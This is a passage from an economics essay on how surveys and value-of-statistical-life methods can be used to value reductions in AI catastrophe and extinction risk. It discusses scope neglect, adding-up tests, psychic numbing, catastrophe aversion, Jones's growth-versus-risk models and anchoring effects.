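In one British study, people offered an average of £137 to reduce the risk of death on a coach trip abroad by 4 in 100,000 and £155 to reduce it by 7 in 100,000, which implies a scope elasticity of about 0.22. The value of a statistical life was £3.4 million from the first figure and £2.2 million from the second. Although respondents in this internal test could see both reductions, 42% offered the same amount for each and 8% offered more for the smaller one.

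Hammitt and Graham also ran their own telephone surveys and found the same weakness. They gave some respondents an analogy for each probability, such as 105 minutes in a year for an annual risk of 20 in 100,000. A later paper by Corso, Hammitt and Graham, in the Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), reports that the analogies did not change how strongly people responded to the size of the risk reduction.

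### Why answers change so little

One explanation is that people put a price on a mental image. When they read about birds dying in oil, they picture a bird with soaked feathers, and the image is much the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000. The amount they offer then reflects how strongly they feel about the problem. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* provides some support for this. Across 16 threats to health or the environment, average willingness to pay correlated closely with simple ratings of each threat's importance. Importance ratings have no natural place for a quantity, so we should expect payments that behave like them to neglect scope.

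Kahneman and Knetsch proposed that people are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause. A person may feel as good after supporting a small programme as after supporting a large one. Many economists were unmoved, because they don't usually care why someone would pay as long as the person would. But the motive matters if a government wants to scale the answer up or down. If someone would pay $50 for the satisfaction of supporting AI safety, the government can't infer from that how much they value a one-percentage-point reduction in risk.

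The evidence for this explanation is mixed. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments whose results were generally inconsistent with the idea that people were making a contribution or enjoying a warm glow. The results also did not fit the idea that people have a fixed mental budget for certain causes. Baron and Greene favoured an explanation based on prominence, roughly that people concentrate on the most striking feature of a question and give the others too little weight.

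People may also fail to grasp the numbers when the survey is about risks, since few have a feeling for the difference between 5 in 100,000 and 10 in 100,000. In the experiment by Corso and colleagues, doubling the risk cut raised the median payment by only 10% among people who saw no visual aid, but by 93% among those who saw the risk as an array of dots. Poor understanding seems to explain much of the neglect in that survey. It can't explain all scope neglect, because 2,000 and 200,000 birds are easy to tell apart. In a survey in Hamilton, Ontario, researchers explained probability with a grid of 1,000 squares, let people practise and tested their comprehension, but the answers still didn't rise in proportion to the risk cut under any of the three statistical models the researchers used.

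Finally, people may not believe what the survey tells them. In a study of Kentucky horse farms, respondents valued preserving all of the farms less than preserving 75% of them, probably because they found full preservation implausible. They may have been valuing the result they expected rather than the one the survey described.

Disbelief could produce the $50 and $65 answers even if people's offers were exactly proportional to the risk reduction they expected. Suppose respondents already think that a rule of this kind would cut the risk by about 0.5 percentage points, and they give that belief a weight of 85% and the survey's figure a weight of 15%. The group told 0.1 points then expects a cut of 0.44 points, and the group told 1 point expects 0.575. If they value each percentage point at about $113, they will offer about $50 and $65.

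In that case neither $50,000 nor $6,500 is the right value per unit, and the researcher could find the right one only by learning what respondents believed. This seems a serious possibility for AI, because many people have opinions about the danger and surveys have no accident record to support their figures.

### How much sensitivity theory requires

Economic theory predicts fairly exactly how much more a person should pay for a larger cut in their own risk of death, when the cuts are small. Hammitt considers someone with an income of $40,000, a 28 in 10,000 chance of dying this year and a value of a statistical life of $5 million. This person would pay slightly less than $500 to reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000, and almost twice as much for twice the reduction.

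Paying for one risk reduction leaves a person with slightly less money, so they will pay slightly less for a second reduction of the same size. The first reduction also makes them slightly more likely to survive and need their money, so they are less willing to spend it. Both effects are tiny when the payment is a small share of income and the reduction is a small share of the person's chance of survival. Hammitt calculates that the person would pay at least 1.95 times as much for twice the reduction, a scope elasticity of at least 0.96.

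The result does not require people to calculate perfectly, since most alternative theories of choice under risk also value small changes in probability roughly in proportion to their size. It can fail if people have thresholds. Someone who regards a risk of 27 in 10,000 as safe and 28 in 10,000 as dangerous would pay to reduce the risk to 27 but nothing to reduce it further. But thresholds could equally make people respond too strongly, if they dismiss a small cut as negligible and take a larger one seriously. Thresholds therefore don't explain well why answers nearly always change too little.

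Theory requires much less of public goods such as wildlife and parks. More of a good thing should not be worth less, but theory doesn't specify how much more it should be worth. People may care a lot about having one protected forest nearby and little about having a tenth. But survey answers may imply preferences too extreme to be plausible. In the bird study, the first 2,000 birds were worth $80 and the next 198,000 were worth $8, so each additional bird was worth about a thousandth as much as each of the first 2,000. Yet even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population, so the additional birds would hardly have made birds less scarce.

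A respondent could still defend these answers by saying the money was for ending a careless practice and had little to do with bird numbers. Some economists argued similarly at the time that people may not see saving birds from oil as equivalent to adding the same number of birds in some other way.

For a given AI catastrophe, each percentage point cut from its probability prevents the same expected harm. The value of a cut should therefore be nearly proportional to its size, as long as the payment is small compared with income. In this respect, a lower chance of catastrophe is more like a reduction in private risk than like other public goods such as forests.

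Very large cuts in risk are an exception. At $10 million per statistical life, a one-percentage-point cut in a person's own chance of death would be worth $100,000, which most households could not pay. Limited budgets could hold the elasticity well below 1 in such cases. But they would not explain the $50 and $65 answers, because a household that can afford $65 a year can usually afford more.

Economists disagree about how strictly to apply the standard even to private risks. At the workshop where Hammitt presented this argument, Carson said that proportionality was nice but not essential, and that evidence from real markets was either missing or inconsistent with it. Carson would be disturbed only if people were unwilling to pay more for larger cuts. Hammitt replied that abandoning proportionality has strange consequences, such as justifying splitting a risk reduction into small pieces.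 A regulator could then make any safety programme look worthwhile by dividing it finely enough. In the invented survey, ten rules that each cut the risk by 0.1 points would be worth $500 if the regulator valued them separately, whereas one rule that cut it by a full point would be worth $65.

### From any response to an adequate one

The main defence of contingent valuation is that scope neglect is avoidable. Carson lists more than 30 studies in which separate samples of people gave significantly different values to different sizes or versions of a good. Nineteen of them involved goods that people value largely without using, such as distant wildlife, for which critics had expected the worst results. The few clear failures tended to have small samples, vague descriptions or hurried methods such as mall and telephone interviews. One researcher found no scope effect in a pilot survey about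 toxins in fish, but found one after making the questionnaire easier to understand.

This evidence rules out the claim that people always ignore scope, but it is less reassuring about how much they respond to it. Carson counted a study as passing if the difference was significant at the 10% level, and the invented survey would pass that test with an elasticity of 0.11. Of the 14 studies that Hammitt and Graham reviewed, 11 found a significant effect, but none found a proportional one. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a survey that fails, so a count of published successes probably overstates how often surveys pass.

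Later work has therefore focused on the size of the response. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, proposed scope elasticity as a measure of whether a difference matters economically as well as statistically. Whitehead simulated the elasticities that common equations for willingness to pay would produce, then found that the elasticities from several real surveys all fell within the simulated range.

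That check is useful but less demanding than it may sound, because a straight-line equation with a positive starting value, like the one Carson fitted to the bird data, can produce any elasticity between zero and one. An elasticity that fits such an equation may still be too low for the decision at hand.

Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, also regard elasticities as perhaps the most promising way to judge whether sensitivity to scope is adequate. Their survey asked about preventing oil spills of four different sizes. With four sizes instead of two, researchers can see whether values rise steadily or jump once and then stay flat. The second pattern would suggest that people had sorted the spills into "small" and "big" and ignored the differences within each category.

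### The adding-up test

Elasticity alone cannot distinguish people who ignore the size of a benefit from people who care less about each additional part. William Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train have promoted the adding-up test to distinguish them. The value people place on a two-part programme should equal the value they place on the first part plus the value they place on the second once they have the first.

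The invented AI survey would need a third group. Researchers would tell these people that an earlier rule had already cut the risk by 0.1 points, and ask what they would pay to cut it by the remaining 0.9. If the first part is worth $50 and the whole is worth $65, the remainder should be worth about $15. An answer near $15 would mean that people value the first tenth of the cut more than the other nine tenths together. But the same low elasticity would predict an answer of $64 for a 0.9-point cut on its own. If the third group offered that much, the two parts would add up to $114, while the whole was valued at only $65. The answers could not then all measure the same stable preferences.

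Desvousges, Mathews and Train ran such a test in a 2015 study, and the answers did not add up. They concluded that contingent valuation had failed a basic test of consistency. In a later paper, Whitehead recounts the argument that followed. Whitehead's 2020 comment questioned the quality of the data and how the survey was carried out, and the three economists replied with a list of 12 mistakes in the comment.

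Economists also disagree about the standard itself. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) responded to an earlier article in which the same three economists relied on the NOAA panel's phrase "inadequate responsiveness". The panel had listed this as a reason to judge a survey unreliable, which left room for disagreement about what counts as adequate. Whitehead accepts that adding up is a test of construct validity but considers it a flawed measure of economic significance. Carson had objected that earlier versions of the test depended on strong assumptions about people's preferences.

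The objection about assumptions is weaker when payments are small. People who receive the first part for free are slightly richer than people who have paid for it, so they may offer slightly more for the second part. But a $50 difference in annual income could hardly raise an answer from $15 to $64.

A more practical difficulty is that the third group might not accept the scenario. They would have to believe that an earlier rule had already made AI somewhat safer, that the remaining risk was as large as the survey stated, and that a second rule would remove another 0.9 points. Respondents who doubted the first rule might value AI safety as a whole rather than the further reduction, and the test would fail even if their preferences were consistent.

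## Valuing catastrophes and human extinction

The scope tests described so far varied the number of birds or the size of a small risk. A survey about AI also has to specify how many people a disaster would kill, from a few thousand to everyone alive. Nobody has experienced deaths near the upper end of that range. A disaster that large might also kill a victim's family, destroy their country and prevent all later generations, so the values economists derived from road accidents or dangerous jobs may not apply.

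### How concern grows with the number of deaths

*Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) describes four ways people's response to a disaster could depend on the number of lives at risk. In the formulas below, X is the response to one victim and N is the number of victims.

| Pattern | Formula | Response to 100 times as many victims |
|---|---|---|
| Every life counts equally | X × N | 100 times as large |
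| Extra concern once a group's survival is in danger | X × N^b, with b above 1 past a threshold | More than 100 times as large |
| Psychophysical numbing | X × N^b, with b between 0 and 1 | 10 times as large if b is 0.5 |
| Psychic numbing | X × N^(−b), with b between 0 and 1 | A tenth as large if b is 0.5 |

They regard the top two rows as defensible moral principles and the bottom two as descriptions of how people often react. In the psychophysical numbing formula, b is the scope elasticity for lives. If b were 0.5, a disaster that killed 8 billion people would seem only about 32 times as bad as one that killed 8 million.

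The best-known evidence for numbing comes from *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997). People judged a programme that saved the same number of lives to be more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. In one study, participants saw more benefit in saving 4,500 people from a refugee camp of 11,000 (41%) than in saving 4,500 from a camp of 250,000 (2%).

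The finding has only partly held up. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One experiment replicated in both attempts, although in one of them the effect was less than half its original size. In all three attempts at the other, participants preferred to save the smaller proportion of lives, the reverse of the original result. Ziano and colleagues discuss possible reasons, including how participants compared the programmes and whether they gave priority to their own country.

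Even the successful replications show only that people respond to proportions. They held the number of lives saved constant, so they can't show whether people ignore it. A survey about AI may therefore get different answers depending on whether it says "80 million lives" or "1% of humanity."

Dickert and colleagues also ran their own study with 41 people in Vienna. Participants imagined distributing up to €5,000 in a village with a food shortage, and most wanted the money to rise in proportion to the number of people in need. The same participants then chose between feeding 102 of 115 starving people and feeding 105 of 247. Most chose the first project, which saved three fewer lives but a much larger share of those in need. Three lives is a small difference, so this is weak evidence about how people would treat a difference of millions. But it shows that people can endorse counting every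 life equally and then not do so in the next question.

Psychic numbing is the stronger claim that concern falls as the number of victims rises. Slovic (2007) argues in *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act* that statistics of mass death don't produce feeling and therefore don't motivate action. Aid figures from two disasters in 2010 seem to fit this claim, but they can't isolate the effect of the number of victims because the disasters also differed in severity and in how easily aid could reach people. Donors gave more than $3 billion after an earthquake in Haiti that affected about 3 million people (roughly $1,000 per person), and $2.2 billion after floods in Pakistan that affected about 20 million (roughly $110 per person).

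If Slovic is right, a government should not use people's emotional reactions to decide how much worse a million deaths are than a thousand. In cases of genocide, he proposes relying on moral argument and on laws and institutions that compel a response.

Most of this research asked about helping strangers, but an AI catastrophe could also kill the respondent. A person's own risk of dying is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the share of people it kills, so to a purely selfish person, a disaster that kills everyone is ten times as threatening as an equally likely one that kills a tenth. Numbing towards strangers need not affect this self-interested part of a respondent's answer.

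### One large accident or many small ones

Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety programmes. One would prevent ten accidents a year that each kill one person. The other would remove a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people. Both save ten lives a year on average, so they have equal value in an analysis that uses the value of a statistical life (VSL). Someone who prefers the second programme is catastrophe averse.

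Psychophysical numbing predicts the opposite preference. If b is 0.5, the large accident seems only 100 times as bad as a single death, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of it seems a hundredth as bad as ten separate deaths. But catastrophic potential makes a technology seem riskier to laypeople, so one might expect catastrophe aversion.

The evidence mostly suggests that people don't value preventing deaths in one large accident more than preventing the same number in smaller ones. The economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes reported in 1995 that people put a higher value on preventing deaths on the London Underground than on the roads. This seemed to be because passengers have little control over their safety, and the possibility of many deaths at once seemed to add little to the value. W. Kip Viscusi found in 2009 that Americans valued preventing deaths from terrorism about as highly as preventing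 traffic deaths, and valued preventing deaths from natural disasters about half as highly. In a 2017 review, Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

One possible explanation is that the ten separate deaths are certain, whereas the large accident will probably never happen. People may prefer to prevent a certain loss and risk an unlikely one.

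These studies concerned accidents from which society would recover, but economic models usually extend the same equality to extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each individual has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, and that taking this into account could justify more caution.

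### Extinction compared with near-extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether people see extinction as a special kind of loss, using a comparison proposed by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted people who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

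They also tested four variations on the basic question. One replaced people with zebras, and another had the catastrophe sterilize people instead of killing them. A third asked participants to remember the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. The last stated that survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way.

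| Version | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

The percentages are the share of people giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad. Every version differed significantly from the basic question except the sterilisation version in the United States. Oxford students gave similar results, at 37% for the basic question and 77% for the very good future. Among 28 people who worked on or cared most about preventing extinction, 86% found it uniquely bad without any prompt.

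Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. Going from no deaths to 80% of people dying adds four times as many deaths as going from 80% to 100%, so anyone who counts only deaths should say that the first difference is greater. Most participants answered as if they were counting only deaths, so the basic result is not scope neglect.

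The question also can't measure how much weight people give to the future. Someone might think each death in the last 20% is three times as bad as each death in the first 80%, because the last deaths would end humanity. They would still say the first difference was greater, so the table would count them as not finding extinction uniquely bad.

The reminder doubled the share who did, which suggests that many people had no settled view. It may have led them to consider something they care about, or they may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Either way, if a survey about AI mentions "catastrophe" without saying whether humanity would recover, each respondent has to decide whether the future is at stake.

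People also give extinction a high priority when asked about it alone, but a lower one when they rank it against other issues. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When a different sample of 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

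This was not because people thought extinction almost impossible. The median American put the chance this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% for prevention to become the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these judgments. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median chance of extinction at which people thought it should become the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but did not raise the priority they gave it relative to healthcare and other issues. In another experiment, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by consequences also had no effect on priorities.

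These results are a reason not to calculate a public valuation of extinction from people's stated probabilities and thresholds. The thresholds changed by half while the priorities did not change, so at least one of these measures does not reflect the tradeoffs people would make.

### Scaling up the value of a statistical life

Given these difficulties, some economists and philosophers prefer not to survey people about catastrophes. They instead multiply the value of a statistical life (VSL), which comes from choices about small risks, by a much larger risk.

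In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) starts with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. This implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual US economic output per person (about $85,000). If the risk would materialise at some point in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that spending 5–10% of income each year could be justified.

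That is what people would pay to eliminate the risk, and safety spending might not achieve that. In Jones's main example, no amount of money can remove more than half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. A rough calculation for a 10-year period goes as follows:

1. Ten years from now, the average person's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, after discounting.
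2. A 1% risk to it is therefore worth 1.2 years of consumption, and the removable half is worth 0.6 years, or 60% of a year's output.
3. Subtracting 20% of output to allow for the limited effectiveness of spending leaves 40%, which would be the share to spend every year.

The full model gives 15.8%. The shortcut overstates the answer because it ignores that further cuts hurt more once people have given up much of their income, and that each extra dollar of safety spending achieves less than the one before.

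Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Optimal spending in the main example would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to a set of policies against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that these policies would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

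The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The measures would therefore cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, saving those lives is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

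The calculation gives no weight to foreigners, and Shulman and Thornley estimate that about $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. They therefore argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter.

### Where the scaling can fail

Both calculations assume that people would value a large cut in risk at the same rate as a small one, but most households could not pay $100,000. Borrowing would not solve this, because the world as a whole has nobody to borrow from. However, income does not limit willingness to accept, the compensation people would require to bear a risk. If the public has a right not to be exposed to the risk, scaling up the VSL may therefore give too low a figure.

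Income limits matter much less for Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost about $1,200 per American over ten years, or roughly $120 a year. The risk cut is also only about five and a half times the 1 in 10,000 that VSL studies often use. Their most uncertain premise is that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This rests on their judgment that the policies would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 possible versions of the coming decade, which no survey of the public could check.

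Another assumption is that dying with everyone else is as bad as dying alone. People who accept a higher wage for a dangerous job expect their children to survive them and inherit their savings. In an extinction, their children would die too, which suggests a higher value for avoiding such a death. Shulman and Thornley also argue that deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic would be more unpleasant than deaths in traffic. But some people may find it less bad to die if they leave nobody behind to grieve.

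A survey could ask people how much they would pay to protect others, but adding this to what people would pay to protect themselves can count benefits twice. Someone who cares about their neighbours cares about both the neighbours' safety and the taxes the neighbours pay for it. Counting only the concern for safety would overstate the value of safety. As Shulman and Thornley point out, this objection does not apply to future generations, because they will not help pay for today's safety measures.

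Deciding how much value to add for future generations is much harder. Jones's main example adds none. Including as many future people as are alive today, each with a life worth twice the average remaining life of a current American, raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of output to 29.5%. There could be far more future people than that, and a government that gave all of them equal weight might have to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today.

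Shulman and Thornley reject such a policy as democratically unacceptable. They would have policy take future generations into account only as far as living citizens are willing to pay to help them. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion, which they think could fund refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild civilisation. They see Schubert and colleagues' results as a sign that arguments about the future could persuade many people. But those participants only had to judge which difference was greater, and did not have to give anything up to prevent extinction.

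The appeal to democracy also applies to the value of a statistical life (VSL). Shulman and Thornley argue that cost-benefit analysis is acceptable because it rarely requires citizens to pay much more than is in their own interests. This argument holds for catastrophes only if people who would pay $1,000 to avoid a small risk would also pay proportionally more to avoid a large one, which nobody has established.

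### How scope elasticity changes the figure

At a VSL of $10 million, eliminating a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is worth $1,000 to a person. To extrapolate to a 1% risk, which is 100 times as large, a researcher multiplies $1,000 by 100 raised to the power of the scope elasticity:

| Scope elasticity | Payment to avoid a 1% risk | Implied value per statistical life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $10 million |
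| 0.5 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| 0.1 | About $1,600 | About $160,000 |

The top row shows Jones's figure of $100,000. An elasticity of 0.1, which is close to what the bird study's defenders found when they reanalysed the data, would reduce that figure by a factor of more than 60.

The choice of row can also reverse the policy conclusion. If the value of life in Jones's main example were $1 million, optimal safety spending in the model would be zero. Spending becomes worthwhile under Jones's approximate formula only when the value exceeds about $3.3 million, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.76. Shulman and Thornley's benefit estimate of $646 billion would fall to about $275 billion at an elasticity of 0.5, less than the package costs. However, they consider the $646 billion estimate very conservative, and their preferred assumptions give a benefit of about $8 trillion, which would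 still be about $1.5 trillion after the same adjustment.

A low elasticity in a survey does not by itself justify a government using that value in these formulas. If people gave similar answers for small and large risks because they didn't understand the numbers, the low elasticity reflects their confusion, and the better estimate is close to the top row until income limits take effect. If they understood the question and meant what they said, the lower rows better represent what they want.

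Scaling up the VSL shows what people would pay to avoid catastrophes if they treated them consistently with everyday risks, while asking people directly shows what they might vote for. A government could use the scaled-up VSL to argue that the public should support a costly safety rule, but it would need direct survey evidence before claiming that the public does support it.

### How much risk economic growth could justify

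The calculations so far assume that AI will be developed and estimate how much to spend on safety. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In a simple model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can stop using the AI at any time and keep the gains.

The best time to stop depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. This ratio is currently about 6 in the United States, and it rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The extra growth is worth the risk until the ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the risk.

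How fast the ratio rises depends on gamma, a number describing the curvature of utility, or how quickly additional consumption loses its value. When gamma is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The ratio then reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years and involves a one in three chance of extinction. When gamma is 2, the ratio reaches 10 after consumption has risen by 57%, which takes about 4.5 years and involves a 4% chance of extinction.

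The difference is this large because utility has an upper limit when gamma is 2. On Jones's scale, death is 0, life at today's average American consumption is 6, and no amount of consumption can raise utility above 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore improve life by only a sixth. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which growth can outweigh the loss from extinction only if utility has no upper limit.

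Longer lives also change the result. In another version of the model, society takes a one-time extinction risk in return for permanent growth of 10% a year. The table shows the largest risk worth taking, with and without medical advances that raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Gamma | Faster growth only | Faster growth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
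| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, because they directly offset the risk of death. Jones finds that giving more weight to future generations can therefore support either caution or risk-taking. It increases both the loss from extinction and the gain from longer lives for all those generations.

People seem far more cautious than these models imply. Half of the Australians in the SARA survey would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and extended lifespans by 20 years. A respondent with 40 years left to live who cared only about their own expected years of life would accept a risk of up to one in three, because a two in three chance of living 60 more years gives the same average as a certain 40.

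A survey could help explain the gap by offering one group a private version of the same bargain, such as a medical treatment that adds 20 years of life but has a 1% chance of killing the patient. If most people accepted the treatment but rejected the AI bargain, the difference would reflect concern for other people and the future, or distrust of AI. If most rejected both, they might be unwilling to gamble with their lives.

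Researchers could also try to measure curvature by asking what risk people would take for different increases in income. With Jones's scale and no other economic growth, the largest acceptable one-time risks would be:

| Permanent increase in income | Gamma of 1 | Gamma of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14% |

If people would accept hardly more risk for a 100-fold increase than for a tenfold one, their answers would fit a gamma of 2. But people who ignored the size of the increase would give the same pattern of answers, so a researcher could mistake scope neglect for strongly curved utility and conclude that the public has good reason to be cautious.

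Asking about longer lives as well would help distinguish scope neglect from curved utility. By the same count of expected years, a person with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 20% for 10 extra years and up to 50% for 40 extra years. If respondents' acceptable risk barely changed with either income or years of life, they would probably be neglecting scope. If it rose steeply with years of life but levelled off with income, that would be much better evidence that their utility is curved.

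## Framing effects and the charge that preferences are invented on the spot

Critics also accuse surveys of the opposite fault to scope neglect, which is that answers respond to things that should not matter, such as a number mentioned just before the question. In *Contingent Valuation* (2012), Jerry Hausman, an economist and long-standing critic of the method, concludes that respondents often have no stable preferences to report and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". The argument has three steps:

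1. A preference can guide policy only if it survives changes to the question that make no difference to the options.
2. Survey answers often do not survive such changes.
3. Surveys therefore create the preferences they claim to measure.

The first two steps do not fully support the third. If new wording moves support for an AI safety rule from 75% to 65%, a majority still supports the rule. If it moves support from 60% to 40%, a government cannot learn from the survey which side has the majority. How much a framing effect matters therefore depends on its size and on the decision the survey is meant to inform.

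### Reversals and anchors

The oldest evidence comes from studies of gambling. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. For example, a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 are both worth $9 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. No single ranking of the bets can explain both answers, and psychologists call this a preference reversal. One explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning it.

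Preferences can also reverse when people judge options side by side instead of one at a time. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment with two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People rated the first candidate higher when they judged the two separately but preferred the second when they compared them directly, presumably because a number of jobs is hard to judge on its own. A 1% chance of an AI catastrophe is probably at least as hard to judge. Separate votes on safety rules could therefore favour a different rule from a choice experiment that shows the rules together.

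In their best-known experiment, Ariely and colleagues showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products. The students with the highest fifth of numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those with the lowest fifth offered $16. A number that influences a later answer like this is called an anchor.

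The students' relative valuations made much more sense. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball. In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise and then stated how much money they would need to hear it again. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents demanded 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents demanded 40. But people asked for more when the noise lasted longer. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, because the first valuation is partly arbitrary and later ones are consistent with it.

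Coherent arbitrariness is a problem for internal scope tests. Suppose researchers ask one group whether they would accept a 2-year delay to cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and ask another group about a 20-year delay. Both groups then state the longest delay they would accept for cuts of different sizes:

| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Group that first considered 2 years | Group that first considered 20 years |
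|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 3 years | 9 years |
| 2 percentage points | 6 years | 18 years |
| 4 percentage points | 12 years | 36 years |

Each group's answers rise in exact proportion to the cut, so both have a scope elasticity of 1. But the tradeoff rate is 3 years per point in one group and 9 in the other. A researcher who surveyed only one group would see consistent answers and would have no sign that the rate depended on the opening question.

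Later research suggests that anchors usually affect people less than they affected the business students. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies of willingness to pay and willingness to accept. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated value was 0.27, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the six products. When the anchor was openly random, the correlation was 0.21, so the anchor explained only about 4% of the variation in answers. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger review of all kinds of numerical judgments, found a large effect overall but a smaller effect or none when the anchors were random numbers.

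That is only partly reassuring, because the numbers in a survey about AI don't look random to respondents. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 when the anchor had some relevance to the good. Someone who reads that a safety rule would cost $200 a year may reasonably take this as a hint about what such rules cost or what other people would pay. But in most surveys researchers assign the cost at random, so it contains no information about either.

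### Paying for safety and being paid to accept risk

Hausman also treats the gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) as evidence that people lack well-defined preferences. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tuncel and Hammitt, 2014) pooled studies that measured both for the same good. The gap was larger for public goods and other goods without a market than for ordinary private goods. It was smaller when people had experience of valuing the good, and when the method gave them a reason to answer truthfully. Hypothetical questions and weak methods did not fully explain the gap.

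This gap counts against surveys only if the two questions should have the same answer. Carson (2012), also titled *Contingent Valuation*, points out that economic theory predicts a large gap for a public good that has no close substitute. Nothing a household can buy would make up for a higher chance of an AI catastrophe, so it could demand far more to accept that risk than it could afford to pay to avoid it. Carson adds that the gap is about as large in markets as in surveys.

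Poor questions may still account for some of the gap. The economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found no significant gap for coffee mugs when they took care to prevent misunderstandings about the procedure, although later experiments show that this result does not hold for all goods and groups of people. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods* (Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar idea in a survey about protecting wetlands in northern Quebec. Each respondent cast a single advisory vote, either on paying for protection or on receiving compensation for going without it. Among people who saw at least a moderate chance that the survey would influence the government, WTA was only 1.0 to 1.2 times WTP. Among those who thought influence unlikely, WTA estimates were implausibly large and imprecise.

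This suggests that part of the gap disappears when people take the vote seriously, though people who expect the government to listen may also differ in other ways. Probably few people think a survey can influence the global pace of AI development, so the gap is likely to be large in surveys on that subject.

### Stable attitudes and invented amounts

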